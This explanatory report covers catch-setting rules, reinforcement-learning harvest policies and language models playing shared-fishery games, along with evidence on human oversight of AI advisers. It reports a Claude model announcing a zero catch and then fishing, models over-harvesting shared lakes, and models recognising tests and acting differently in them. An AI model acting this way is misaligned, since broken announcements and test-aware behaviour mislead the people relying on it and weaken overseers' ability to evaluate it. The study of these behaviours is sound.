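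The 2025 check found a problem that the members had caused by cutting funding for gene tagging. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, warned that if the cuts continued, the commission would need a new, fully tested procedure, because the existing one relied on data that would no longer be collected. The committee declared exceptional circumstances but kept the limit. That October the members restored full funding, though only for 2026. The annual check had revealed the problem before it affected a catch limit.

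The gene-tagging series also lacked a figure for 2020, when poor fishing and the pandemic stopped the fieldwork. Unlike the snow crab managers, the tuna commission had a rule for missing years, which gives them no weight in the average. Preece and colleagues therefore considered the problem minor. But when the committee's advisers asked how missing years affect the rule's performance, they learned that nobody had tested it.

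The most difficult case involved catch rates. The 2024 index was the highest since the series began in 1969 and was at the edge of the simulated range. The model was again predicting high catch rates in places where no one had fished, and crews may also have started keeping more small fish. In 2026 the committee declared the 2025 figure exceptional but kept the limit of 23,647 tonnes, because the trend was positive and so the risk to the stock was low. The members agreed in October 2026, according to CCSBT.

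This reasoning is partly circular, because a positive trend in the index is not good evidence of low risk if the index is wrong. The northern cod assessors made a similar mistake when they accepted a welcome survey result too easily. The tuna scientists, however, looked hard for faults in their favourable result, and the gene tagging and low fishing rate independently supported it. Keeping the limit was probably safe, but the evidence for the full 3,000-tonne increase was weaker than the formula implied.

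### Deference to a rule

Unusually, the tuna commission's members examine the rule in advance and then defer to it instead of renegotiating each recommendation. Bentley and Stokes, in *Fisheries management procedures*, describe this approach as less subjective and more transparent than usual decision-making. A member who dislikes the result can't simply produce a rival assessment, as members did in the 1990s. Assessments still take place, but they are now used to check progress and help detect exceptional circumstances.

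The 2011 resolution let the members depart from the rule because of information the rule didn't already include, and since 2021 they have been able to consider data from the sashimi market and Australian tuna ranches before setting the catch limit. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, which wants the commission to adopt the rule's results automatically, told Mongabay that the members had so far always used those results.

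Members still argue about how to divide the catch. In 2025 Indonesia asked for at least 3,000 tonnes a year instead of 1,366. When the other members refused, it said it would reconsider its membership. The rule also can't stop members from catching more than their share. Indonesia caught about 457 tonnes too much in 2019 and 2020 and is offsetting the excess by 2026, according to CCSBT (2025). But scientists had included plausible illegal catches in the simulated fisheries, so the Cape Town Procedure should work despite some cheating.

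### What the tests can miss

Simulation can only compare the rules that someone has proposed. The Bali Procedure was the average of two finalists, and a better rule may never have been proposed. Scientists can add candidates at each six-year review, and machine search can now try far more of them than people would write by hand. But a larger search doesn't help if the operating models are wrong, because it will find the rule that best suits those models.

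The simulated range may also be too narrow. Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015) report in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* that the tests covered scenarios from pessimistic to optimistic. But in 2018 a similar exercise for snow crab would have needed a model with a food shortage that no survey had recorded. The commission uses a yearly check to address this problem, but the check can detect a surprise only after it appears in the data, and some false alarms are inevitable. Even if the models are perfect, one data series has about a 26% chance of leaving its 95% range at least once in six years (1 − 0.95⁶), assuming the years are independent.

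A rule can also entrench a poor target. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecology researcher at the University of Miami, told Mongabay that a top predator at less than a quarter of its historic numbers is not a success story, and called the 30% target "a sad conservation goal". The members raised the target from 20% to 30% when they replaced the rule, and the 2026 assessment suggests that 30% is close to the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. That is a good defence of the target if the aim is to catch tuna, but some people want more tuna left in the ocean for their own sake or for the food web, and simulations can't settle that disagreement. The stock may now reach 30% by 2028, seven years early, so the 2027 review is a natural time to reconsider the target.

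### Atlantic bluefin tuna

In 2022 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a management procedure for Atlantic bluefin, a related species. This case is more complicated because an eastern and a western stock mix at sea, so each fishery catches some fish from the other stock. In November 2025 the members used the procedure to set limits for 2026 to 2028. The Fisherman's *U.S. Gets Small Increase in Bluefin for ‘26* reports that the western limit rose about 13%, to 3,081.6 tonnes, and the eastern limit rose 19.3%, to 48,403 tonnes. Here too the argument was largely about shares. Europêche, which represents EU fishing companies, called the deal "bittersweet" because it also admitted new countries to the fishery.

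The Atlantic scientists soon faced the question of exceptional circumstances as well. In April 2025 they reviewed a new estimate of the western spawning stock, based on identifying related fish. The estimate was relevant to the main uncertainty in their simulations. Aerial surveys had also become less frequent. The group did not decide at that meeting whether the new estimate counted as an exceptional circumstance (ICCAT, 2025). By March 2026 it was checking the state of the stocks and discussing a review of the simulations (ICCAT, *Report of the 2026 First Intersessional Meeting*, 2026).

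## AI systems setting catches in simulated fisheries

The tuna commission's scientists wrote candidate catch rules by hand and used simulation to choose between them. In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds the rule itself. It starts with an arbitrary rule, then repeatedly tries it on a simulated fishery and adjusts it to earn a higher score.

Researchers call the program an agent and the simulated fishery its environment. Each simulated year, the agent receives observations, such as a survey's estimate of the stock, and chooses an action, such as the share of the fish to harvest. The environment then calculates the next year's stock and returns a reward, such as the weight of the catch. The agent's rule for choosing actions is often a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. After each batch of simulated years, a training algorithm changes those numbers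 so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely.

The agent has to aim to maximise its total reward over many years. For comparison, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an agent that maximises each period's profit and ignores the future. In a simulated fishery with logistic growth, this agent reduces the stock to zero in about 15 steps. That fishery is simple enough for a computer to calculate the best policy almost exactly, so researchers can measure how far each learning method falls short of it. Most fish populations are too complicated for this calculation.

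### Walleye in Alberta

In about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada, managers can limit the total catch of walleye, a freshwater predator that anglers prize, by distributing a special licence through a lottery. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to set the harvest rate in a simulated lake of this kind. Members of the group had published an introduction to reinforcement learning for ecologists in 2022. Their 2023 study of learned policies for three interacting species assumed exact fish counts, while the walleye study adds fish of different ages and surveys with errors.

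The simulated population has 20 age classes. In most years recruitment varies moderately, but each year there is a 2.5% chance of a year class 10 to 30 times the usual size. A lake gets one every 40 years on average, so each simulation ran for 1,000 years to include about 25. The agent does not observe the age classes. One network received only a survey estimate of the stock's total weight, with a typical error of 10%. A second network also received the average weight of a fish, with the same error, which helps distinguish many small fish from a few large ones.

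The researchers trained separate networks for three goals. The first was the largest total catch. The second was a steadier catch, scored by raising each year's catch to the power 0.6. Two years with a catch of 1 then score 2, while a catch of 2 followed by an empty year scores about 1.5. The third was trophy fish, counting only walleye older than ten years. Training covered six million simulated years and took under two hours on a single graphics processor.

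Three simpler rules served as comparisons for the networks. The first took the same share of the fish every year. The second was the Canadian government's standard precautionary rule, which bans fishing below one stock size, allows the full harvest rate above a larger one, and raises the rate gradually in between. The third had the same shape, but a search program tuned its three numbers for each goal. The table gives average scores from 500 new simulations.

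| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Tuned three-number rule | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Network that sees stock size | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Network that also sees average weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

(The total-catch and trophy scores are kilograms per hectare of lake over 1,000 years. The steady-catch scores use a different scale.)

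For total catch, the networks did no better than the tuned rule, which people can read at a glance. The tuned rule bans fishing when the survey finds less than 0.42 kilograms of walleye per hectare and takes 63% of the catchable fish when there are more than 2.13 kilograms per hectare. The constant rule takes 13.2% whatever the survey finds, yet the tuned rule's total catch was only about 7% larger than the constant rule's.

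Some of the searches also failed to find better rules that were available. For steady catches, the network that was also given the fish's average weight did worse than the one that wasn't, although it could have learned to ignore the weight. For trophy fish, the tuned rule scored 88.5, although its three numbers could have been set to copy the constant rate, which scored 96.4. With 500 simulations, that gap is too large to be luck. A developer who had tested only the tuned rule would not have known that the simpler constant rate was better.

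### Fishing in bursts

The second network's trophy score was 32% higher than the next best. Part of this advantage must come from the extra measurement, average weight, because the network without it scored only 92.7. But none of the simple rules could use average weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage required a neural network.

When a large year class appears, average fish weight drops, and the network allows little or no fishing. When those fish are about 8 to 15 years old, it sets a harvest of up to about 75% of the catchable stock in a short burst. The delay makes sense because walleye can be caught from about age five but don't count as trophies until they are older than ten. By the study's equations, fishing steadily at 8.4%, the best constant rate for trophies, would leave about 38% fewer fish alive at age 11 than no fishing.

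When the stock is already large, the network's policy lowers the harvest rate as the stock grows further, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues call highly non-intuitive. Perhaps a very large stock usually contains a big year class that is still growing, so waiting yields a larger catch. Or training may have included too few years with such large stocks for the network to learn a good response.

A manager could investigate the odd part of the rule without understanding the network's thousands of numbers. The network has only two inputs, so a graph can show the harvest rate for every combination of stock size and average weight, and the researchers published one. The manager could then change the rule so that the harvest rate stays level at high stock sizes, and run the simulations again. If the score hardly changes, the odd part is probably an accident of training. If the score falls, the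 manager can check the simulations to see which years caused the loss.

A second test would be to write a plain rule based on the same idea, such as "don't fish while the average weight is below a set level, and otherwise take a fixed share". If this rule kept most of the 32% gain, managers could use it instead and explain it to anglers. Separate work also supports fishing in bursts. In 1969 Carl Walters, who co-wrote the study, showed that it can be best when people can't avoid catching fish of all ages.

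The simulator's assumptions need testing too. Its survey errors are independent from one year to the next, so an overestimate rarely lasts. But the northern cod assessments were too high for years in a row, and a network that takes 75% of an overestimated stock could do serious damage. The trophy score also doesn't penalize years with little or no fishing between the bursts, which anglers would notice.

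### Language models that share a lake

A language model can play a fishery game without special training because it can read the rules and reply in words. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a widely used test of this kind. Five copies of the same model act as fishers who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

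The researchers tested 15 models on this game and on two others with the same arithmetic, one about grazing sheep and one about polluting a river. Most models never got through the full 12 months. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got through all 12 in 8 of 15 runs. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, it got through in a third of the runs.

Without conversation between agents, the better models overused the resource by 22% more. Groups also lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues based the warning on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

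*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year in every run. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month, when each of its five agents took 20 tons and together they emptied the lake. With the added sentence, each agent took the ideal 10 tons every month.

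The same team then kept the arithmetic but changed the story, so that the agents had to remove trash from a shared house. Most of the models that had emptied the lake now lasted the full year, including GPT-4o-mini. A model's success therefore depended partly on the story, even though the best strategy was the same in both.

Agents in GovSim compete for fish, whereas an adviser recommends a catch limit for everyone, so the game tests restraint and negotiation as much as knowledge of fish. The agents also know exactly how many fish there are and how fast the population grows.

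### Newer models and shrinking lakes

Newer models have done better in some versions of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw money from a shared pool that doubled each round. When the agents were equals, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. This game was easier than GovSim because each agent also received a quarter of whatever the group left in the pool, so restraint was rewarded immediately.

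The results changed when one agent, the "king", could move last and take everything that remained. GPT-5 then failed in all five runs and o3 in three, while the older GPT-4o still succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini could work out a sustainable catch, choosing one in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, but with a king it still took more, and its groups collapsed after one round.

The lake itself changes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026). Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out if its catch and savings can't cover that. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. In some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how many of the 40 runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

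| Most fish the lake can hold | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 21 | 30 |
| Falls to 65 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls to 56 | 0 | 1 |

The improvement in the first row could be luck, because the study made six comparisons. The second row is the most relevant to a fishery with a changing climate. Its early surplus was just large enough to cover the later shortage, so a group that planned well from the start could have kept everyone fed, but almost no group did. However, the test left no room for even small mistakes, and developers had already released stronger models than these eight. In the third row, fishing alone could not feed five agents, so the group needed outside reserves or fewer members.

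Letting the models reason at length before acting raised the result in the third lake from 1 run to 11. By contrast, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than others in public goods games, in which players pay into a shared fund and can profit by letting others pay. More reasoning may help a group find a plan but make its members less likely to cooperate when each can gain by cheating.

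Wording had a large effect too. Rehm asked the models to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake that couldn't support everyone. They accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. A manager who asks a language model for a catch limit should word the question several ways and see whether the number changes.

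Agents can also act differently from what they announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then caught five fish. It reasoned that the others had taken none and that the lake could sustain a catch of up to nine. The catch didn't endanger the stock, but nobody could have relied on the announcement for planning.

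### GPT-4o runs a fishing fleet

In *Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making*, Paranoan, Putranti and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a task closer to real management. They rebuilt a fishing game that the economist Erling Moxnes had given to human players in the 1990s. Each year for 20 years, the player decides how many boats to order and what share of the fleet to keep in port. GPT-4o scored 22,500, against 20,000 for the human players. The researchers describe its play as more cautious and say it avoided the human players' mistakes.

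The transcript supports the first claim better than the second. GPT-4o's policy was reasonable, but its explanations were sometimes wrong. It ordered one boat at the start, which gave it two. From year 4 it kept 10% of the fleet in port, and was still doing so in year 14. It repeatedly said this would let the fish recover, but the stock fell every year, from 13,195 tonnes at the start to 10,462 in year 14. In year 4 it treated a drop in revenue as a sign of pressure on the fish, although the catch had fallen mainly because it had just kept boats in port.

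*Supplementary Materials for Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making* (2025) gives the game's equations and GPT-4o's instructions, which were to maximise a weighted sum of the fleet's equity (its value minus debt) and the fish left after 20 years. Each remaining tonne added 1.09 to the score, so about half of GPT-4o's final score came from uncaught fish. The game can add random errors to the catch, recruitment and stock estimates, but the researchers set these errors to zero, so GPT-4o received the exact size of the stock every year.

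The accounts also contain an apparent error that hurt GPT-4o. GPT-4o ordered one boat, but the fleet's value and debt both rose by the price of a boat two years in a row, so the fleet paid interest on a boat it never received. The table below includes a rough correction for this and a player who never orders a boat. Only the scores in the first two rows reflect actual play, and the other figures are mostly estimates from the published equations.

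| Player | Final equity | Fish left (tonnes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 13,600 | 5,800 | 20,000 |
| GPT-4o, as reported | 11,100 | 10,400 | 22,500 |
| One boat throughout | 10,600 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| GPT-4o, charged for one boat | 14,200 | 10,400 | 25,500 |

With the correction, GPT-4o does slightly better than the human benchmark on money and leaves almost twice as many fish. But the human benchmark is a low standard, because a player who did nothing for 20 years would also have beaten it easily. *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* reports a similar pattern in a simulated factory, where ChatGPT agents controlled production better than people did, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule.

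The fleet study used one model and one run, so nobody knows how much GPT-4o's play would vary if it started again.

### Whether the model knew the answer

Paranoan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have recalled a good policy from its training data instead of working one out. Moxnes published his fishing experiment in 1998, and fisheries textbooks explain how to find the maximum sustainable yield. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of GovSim, whose code has been public since 2024.

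An example in *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent has worked out an answer or remembered it. An agent playing GovSim describes the lake as a logistic growth model with a carrying capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 1, looks for the best sustainable harvest, and asks for 10 tons. The textbook formula for logistic growth gives a total of 25 tons (1 × 100 / 4), or 5 tons for each of the five agents. But GovSim's fish double instead, so 10 tons each is the right answer. The agent may have worked this out from the rules it was given, even though it wrongly called them logistic growth, or it may have remembered the number from the original GovSim paper.

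Researchers could test whether a model understands the fishery or only recalls a policy by changing the game. They could give the fish an unusual growth rate, remove familiar terms, or halve the carrying capacity partway through without telling the model. A model that understands the fishery should cut the catch when the stock falls faster than expected, rather than keep using a recalled policy. Researchers would also have to consider whether the model recognises that it is being tested, since that may change how it acts.

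A rule that an AI system recalls from textbooks may be a good one, and human managers rely on textbooks too. But the textbook answer depends on the growth rate and the carrying capacity, which these games often provide or keep constant. Estimating them is much of the work of managing a real fishery.

### What AI does in real fisheries

In 2026, AI systems in fisheries mostly gather or interpret information, as in the European work on identifying catches. EDM, a related method, already supports assessments of Gulf of Mexico shrimp.

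Other projects focus on what people know about a fishery. NCEAS, an ecological research centre in California, hosts a group that is testing whether AI can help managers analyse interviews and workshops with people in Gulf fisheries. The group first met in person in December 2025, and its case studies are under way. If the tools work, managers could take far more testimony into account, including warnings like those Newfoundland's inshore fishers gave in the 1980s.

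The trade publication World Fishing describes a neural network that forecasts where fish will gather, trained on about 1.5 million hours of trawling by Icelandic vessels since 2000. Its developer markets it to skippers and managers. If many crews adopt such a tool, their catch rates could mislead a stock assessment, as catch rates did for northern cod.

None of these systems sets catch limits. *Integrating AI into fisheries management to improve socio-ecological decision making* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a review of published research found a notable gap in AI for the "control" side of management, which usually means the rules on who may fish and how much. An agency may have tried this without it appearing in the research, but managers have no established example to learn from.

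### From the simulator to a lake

The final test of the walleye networks used new random years, but these came from the same equations used in training. The test therefore can't detect errors in how the equations represent walleye growth or the frequency of large year classes. The scores show that training found good rules for the simulated lake, but how well those rules would work in Alberta's lakes depends on how closely the simulation matches those lakes.

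Alberta would be an unusually good place to test the network's rule. Managers could use it in some lakes and the existing rules in others, then compare the catches. A single lake has a 36% chance of producing no large year class in 40 years, but at the same odds, 30 lakes would together produce about three every four years.

The trial would still be slow, because the network waits 8 years or more after a large year class before fishing it heavily. Anglers would give up some of their catch for most of a decade before anyone knew whether the wait was worthwhile. If good weather produces large year classes in many lakes at once, 30 lakes would also provide far fewer than 30 independent tests.

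## How far to follow an AI adviser

A trial of the walleye network would take most of a decade, so Alberta's managers would have to decide how far to trust the network before the trial produced results. Managers and researchers have faced the same problem with older kinds of advice. The table compares what they trusted, how they learned of errors and what happened.

| Case | What people trusted | How errors showed | How fast | Who could overrule | Result |
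|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | One stock assessment | New data, revised estimates | About 2 years | Fisheries minister | Collapse, closure in 1992 |
| Fraser sockeye | A forecast, then counts | Test catches, sonar | Days to weeks | Fraser River Panel | Poor forecasts, corrected during the season |
| EDM | Forecasts from similar past states | Later counts | A year or more | Nobody needed to, as few managers used it | Often better forecasts |
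| Boettiger's simulations | The most accurate model | Barely, since forecasts looked good | Slowly or never | Simulated manager | Fewer fish, smaller catches |
| Snow crab | A survey and a projection | Later surveys, one of them cancelled | 1 to 3 years | State of Alaska | About 90% of the crab lost |
| Mallards | Several weighted models | Yearly counts | 1 year for numbers, over 24 for the effect of hunting | Federal regulators | Liberal seasons throughout |
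| Bluefin tuna | A rule tested in simulation | Yearly checks | About a year | Commission members | Stock doubled in 11 years |
| AI in simulated fisheries | Trained networks, language models | Scores over many runs | Hours | Researchers | Good rules for one lake, many collapses in shared-lake games |

Eight cases can't prove which arrangement works best, because the animals, the money and the laws also differed. Cod and tuna are the most useful comparison because catch rates were doubtful in both fisheries. Canada's managers relied on a single assessment, while the tuna commission tested its rule on pessimistic versions of the fishery and checked for problems every year. Somebody had the power to overrule advice in every real fishery, so that power doesn't explain the difference. In 1989 Canada's minister used it to allow almost twice the cod catch that the target rate implied.

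### Standards to settle before acting

A manager should test an adviser's whole decision rule in simulation, because an adviser can forecast accurately and still give bad advice. Boettiger's work directly supports this standard, and the tuna commission already follows it. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* (Benson, Cooper and Carruthers, 2016) used the same method to compare the US approach to rebuilding depleted stocks with three alternatives, across six types of fish life history and five kinds of fishery. A manager's simulations must include some fisheries that break the assumptions in the adviser's own model, because otherwise the test would take those assumptions for granted.

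Evidence from medicine supports Boettiger's remedy of using a more varied set of models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined doctors and AI models did better than either alone because people and models made different errors. Three language models trained on much the same text may lack this advantage. If three advisers each miss 20% of declines, all three will miss the same decline only 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when one shared fault causes them all. This suggests that a manager should look for advisers that sometimes disagree.

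An adviser's authority should depend on how soon people can see its errors and whether they can undo them. This standard is also an inference, mainly from comparing sockeye with cod. A rough measure of the risk is the excess catch per year multiplied by the number of years before anyone notices and acts. In a fishery that runs all year, an excess of 25 tonnes a year removes about 2 extra tonnes of fish if it is found and corrected within a month, and 100 tonnes if that takes four years. It could therefore be reasonable to let an AI system open and close a closely counted salmon fishery, within limits people set, long before letting it choose a cod quota.

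A cap on each change to a catch limit, like the tuna commission's, limits the damage from one bad recommendation. Managers should cap increases more tightly than cuts, so that they can still cut quickly in a collapse like the snow crab's. This recommendation is an inference, and its drawback is that crews would lose income quickly after a false alarm and regain it slowly.

People should also write down in advance what would justify overruling the adviser. The tuna commission's provisions on exceptional circumstances state this standard, and the Fraser River Panel's override in July 2026 shows why it helps.

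### A person who reviews each recommendation

Many proposals for AI in government rely on a person to review each recommendation. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds this safeguard in the White House's policy framework for AI and in new state legislation. The fisheries consultancy FISHBIO (2026) goes further, writing that AI "should never be expected to make management decisions".

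*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. When the task was to choose between set options, the shortfall was 0.27.

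The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
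| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

A fishery manager rarely knows which row of that table applies, because nobody sees the result of a catch limit that wasn't tried. The researchers, by contrast, knew which hotel reviews were fake. Review should help if the manager knows something that the adviser doesn't, such as what inshore crews are seeing. If the adviser has the same information and uses it better, routine adjustments will probably make its numbers worse. AI systems have improved since 2023 and now outperform people at more tasks. However, the experiments measured average performance. A reviewer who prevents one collapse in 30 years might be worth having, even if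 most of the reviewer's other changes do slight harm.

Courts provide more realistic evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a comparison in which judges who had a risk-assessment tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The review also reports that some judges outperform algorithms, so a rule banning overrides would waste their skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier practice.

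Other reviewers accept too much, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants switched from their first answer to a wrong one suggested by an AI system in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people notice a danger that the AI never mentions, which a reviewer of the 2018 snow crab projection would have needed to do.

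Much of the research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A quota decision takes months and involves scientists, officials and fishers, so the effects found in those tasks may be quite different in size there.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and proposes instead that agencies be required to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The tuna commission's advance testing is similar, and it allows the yearly check to be narrower than a review of every number.

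If an agency relies on reviewers, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling them they may override the system, ensuring that doing so does not harm their careers, and training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. A fisheries agency could insert deliberately bad recommendations for simulated stocks into a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer detects. It could also have reviewers record their own catch limits before seeing the adviser's. Over several seasons, those records would show whether the reviewers' changes helped.

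### The harm from ignoring advice

Governments can also do harm by trusting their advisers too little. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives scientific advice on catches in the north-east Atlantic. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) compared 79 of the limits for 2026 with ICES advice. They found that 31 were in line with it, down from 36 in each of the two previous years, while 46 were not and two could not be scored. Limits should be more cautious when scientists have too little data for a full assessment, but only 3 of the 20 limits set in such cases were in line with the advice.

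A failure doesn't always mean that ministers chose a number above the advice. If a limit covers a different area from the stock, it can also fail because total catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the previous three years. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government counted only 18 stocks for which it had set limits above the headline advice. Some of those limits allow for unavoidable catches of depleted fish in mixed fisheries. (Campaigners cite 46 failures out of 79 for 2025, as Cahill reports, but this appears to be the official figure for 2026.)

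The UK publishes reasons for some of these decisions. *Change of circumstances in fishing opportunities for British fishing boats* (2025) acknowledges that the limit for Celtic Sea whiting exceeds the headline advice, and argues that agreement with neighbouring countries will help make fishing sustainable. Publishing this is useful, but the same reason would apply to almost any limit the countries agreed on.

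In October 2026, 29 marine scientists wrote to the UK government that countries had set mackerel limits above the scientific advice in 23 of the past 29 years (Strong, 2026, *Scientists press UK on fishing quotas*). Cahill reports that the weight of adult mackerel fell by 78% between 2016 and 2025. Heavy fishing probably contributed. Mike Cohen, who leads the National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations, argues that climate change and shifting fish populations are also important causes of changes in UK stocks.

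The advice for 2027 was then 352,938 tonnes, 102% more than for 2026. Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that an industry leader said the improvement "vindicates" the way countries had set the 2026 limit. The improvement doesn't vindicate it, because nobody knows how many mackerel there would have been if the countries had followed the advice.

NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same recommendation as an 11% cut. Both descriptions can be correct, because the 102% is the change from one year's advice to the next, while the 11% is apparently measured against what boats were catching. An 11% cut to 352,938 tonnes implies a starting point of about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised for 2026. An AI adviser should state which baseline it uses.

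Fish stocks worldwide tend to be in better condition where management is intensive. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, found that regions with less-developed management have, on average, three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of assessed stocks. Management may not explain the whole gap, because places that can afford assessments also differ in other ways. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, add that the apparent recovery of assessed stocks depends on how researchers average them. Still, a manager who rejects an AI adviser needs some other basis for the limit, and the mackerel negotiations are a discouraging example of the alternative.

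### How a language model differs from a catch rule

Unlike the tuna commission's formula, a general-purpose language model may change between seasons, because its developer can replace it. The old version's record is then weak evidence of how good the new version's advice will be. The model can also produce a fluent reply to every objection, and a manager who runs out of objections may mistake that for evidence that the advice is sound.

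Some models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from testing at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Good results in simulation are weaker evidence about a language model if it can recognise tests. Suppose a fixed catch rule gets through 300 simulated fisheries without a serious failure. If the simulations are realistic, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. (With no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit.) But if a language model with the same record recognises 270 of the simulations as tests, only the other 30 show how it acts when it takes a decision to be real. The upper limit rises to 10%, and the testers may not know which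 30 to count. If the model recognises all 300, the simulations set no upper limit on its failure rate in real decisions.

The model might give a textbook answer to a problem that looks like a textbook exercise but treat a real request from a struggling fishing port differently, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

An agency can avoid much of this problem by asking the language model to write a harvest control rule instead of a new recommendation each year. People can read the rule, test it in simulation and keep it unchanged. The model could still write a bad rule, but a written formula works the same way in a test as in use, so the test results would apply to the rule that sets the catch. Trained networks like the walleye ones have the same advantage if nobody retrains them after testing. An agency that prefers yearly advice from a language model should keep using the version it tested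 and treat any replacement as a new adviser.

### What law and guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

The article probably does not cover advice on catch limits. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as hiring, law enforcement or deciding who gets public benefits. Fisheries management is not listed, although a system that helped police illegal fishing might count as law enforcement. The duties have also not taken effect yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review,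 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

*Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Marine Research, Fisheries and Environmental Management* (Fernandes-Salvador, Borja and colleagues, 2026) proposes voluntary guidance for AI systems: they should be legally and economically viable, their data should be well governed, and developers should validate them rigorously. ZMT (2026), a German marine research centre that took part in the work, lists quota allocation among the decisions such systems could support. It recommends checking results against independent data, for example by comparing an automated catch analysis with samples taken by hand in port. It also wants AI to reinforce human decisions instead of replacing them.

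Checks like these work well for a system that measures something, but catch advice cannot be checked against anything like the port sample. The low-capacity model in the earlier example would have passed any comparison with real counts and still given poor advice.

### A recommended rise of 40%

Suppose an AI adviser recommends raising a small fishery's catch limit from 100 to 140 tonnes. Regulators sometimes approve increases this large. For 2027, EU ministers raised the Baltic sprat limit by 44%, in line with scientific advice, and the central Baltic herring limit by 71%, which was still below the advised level (The Brussels Times, *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*, 2026).

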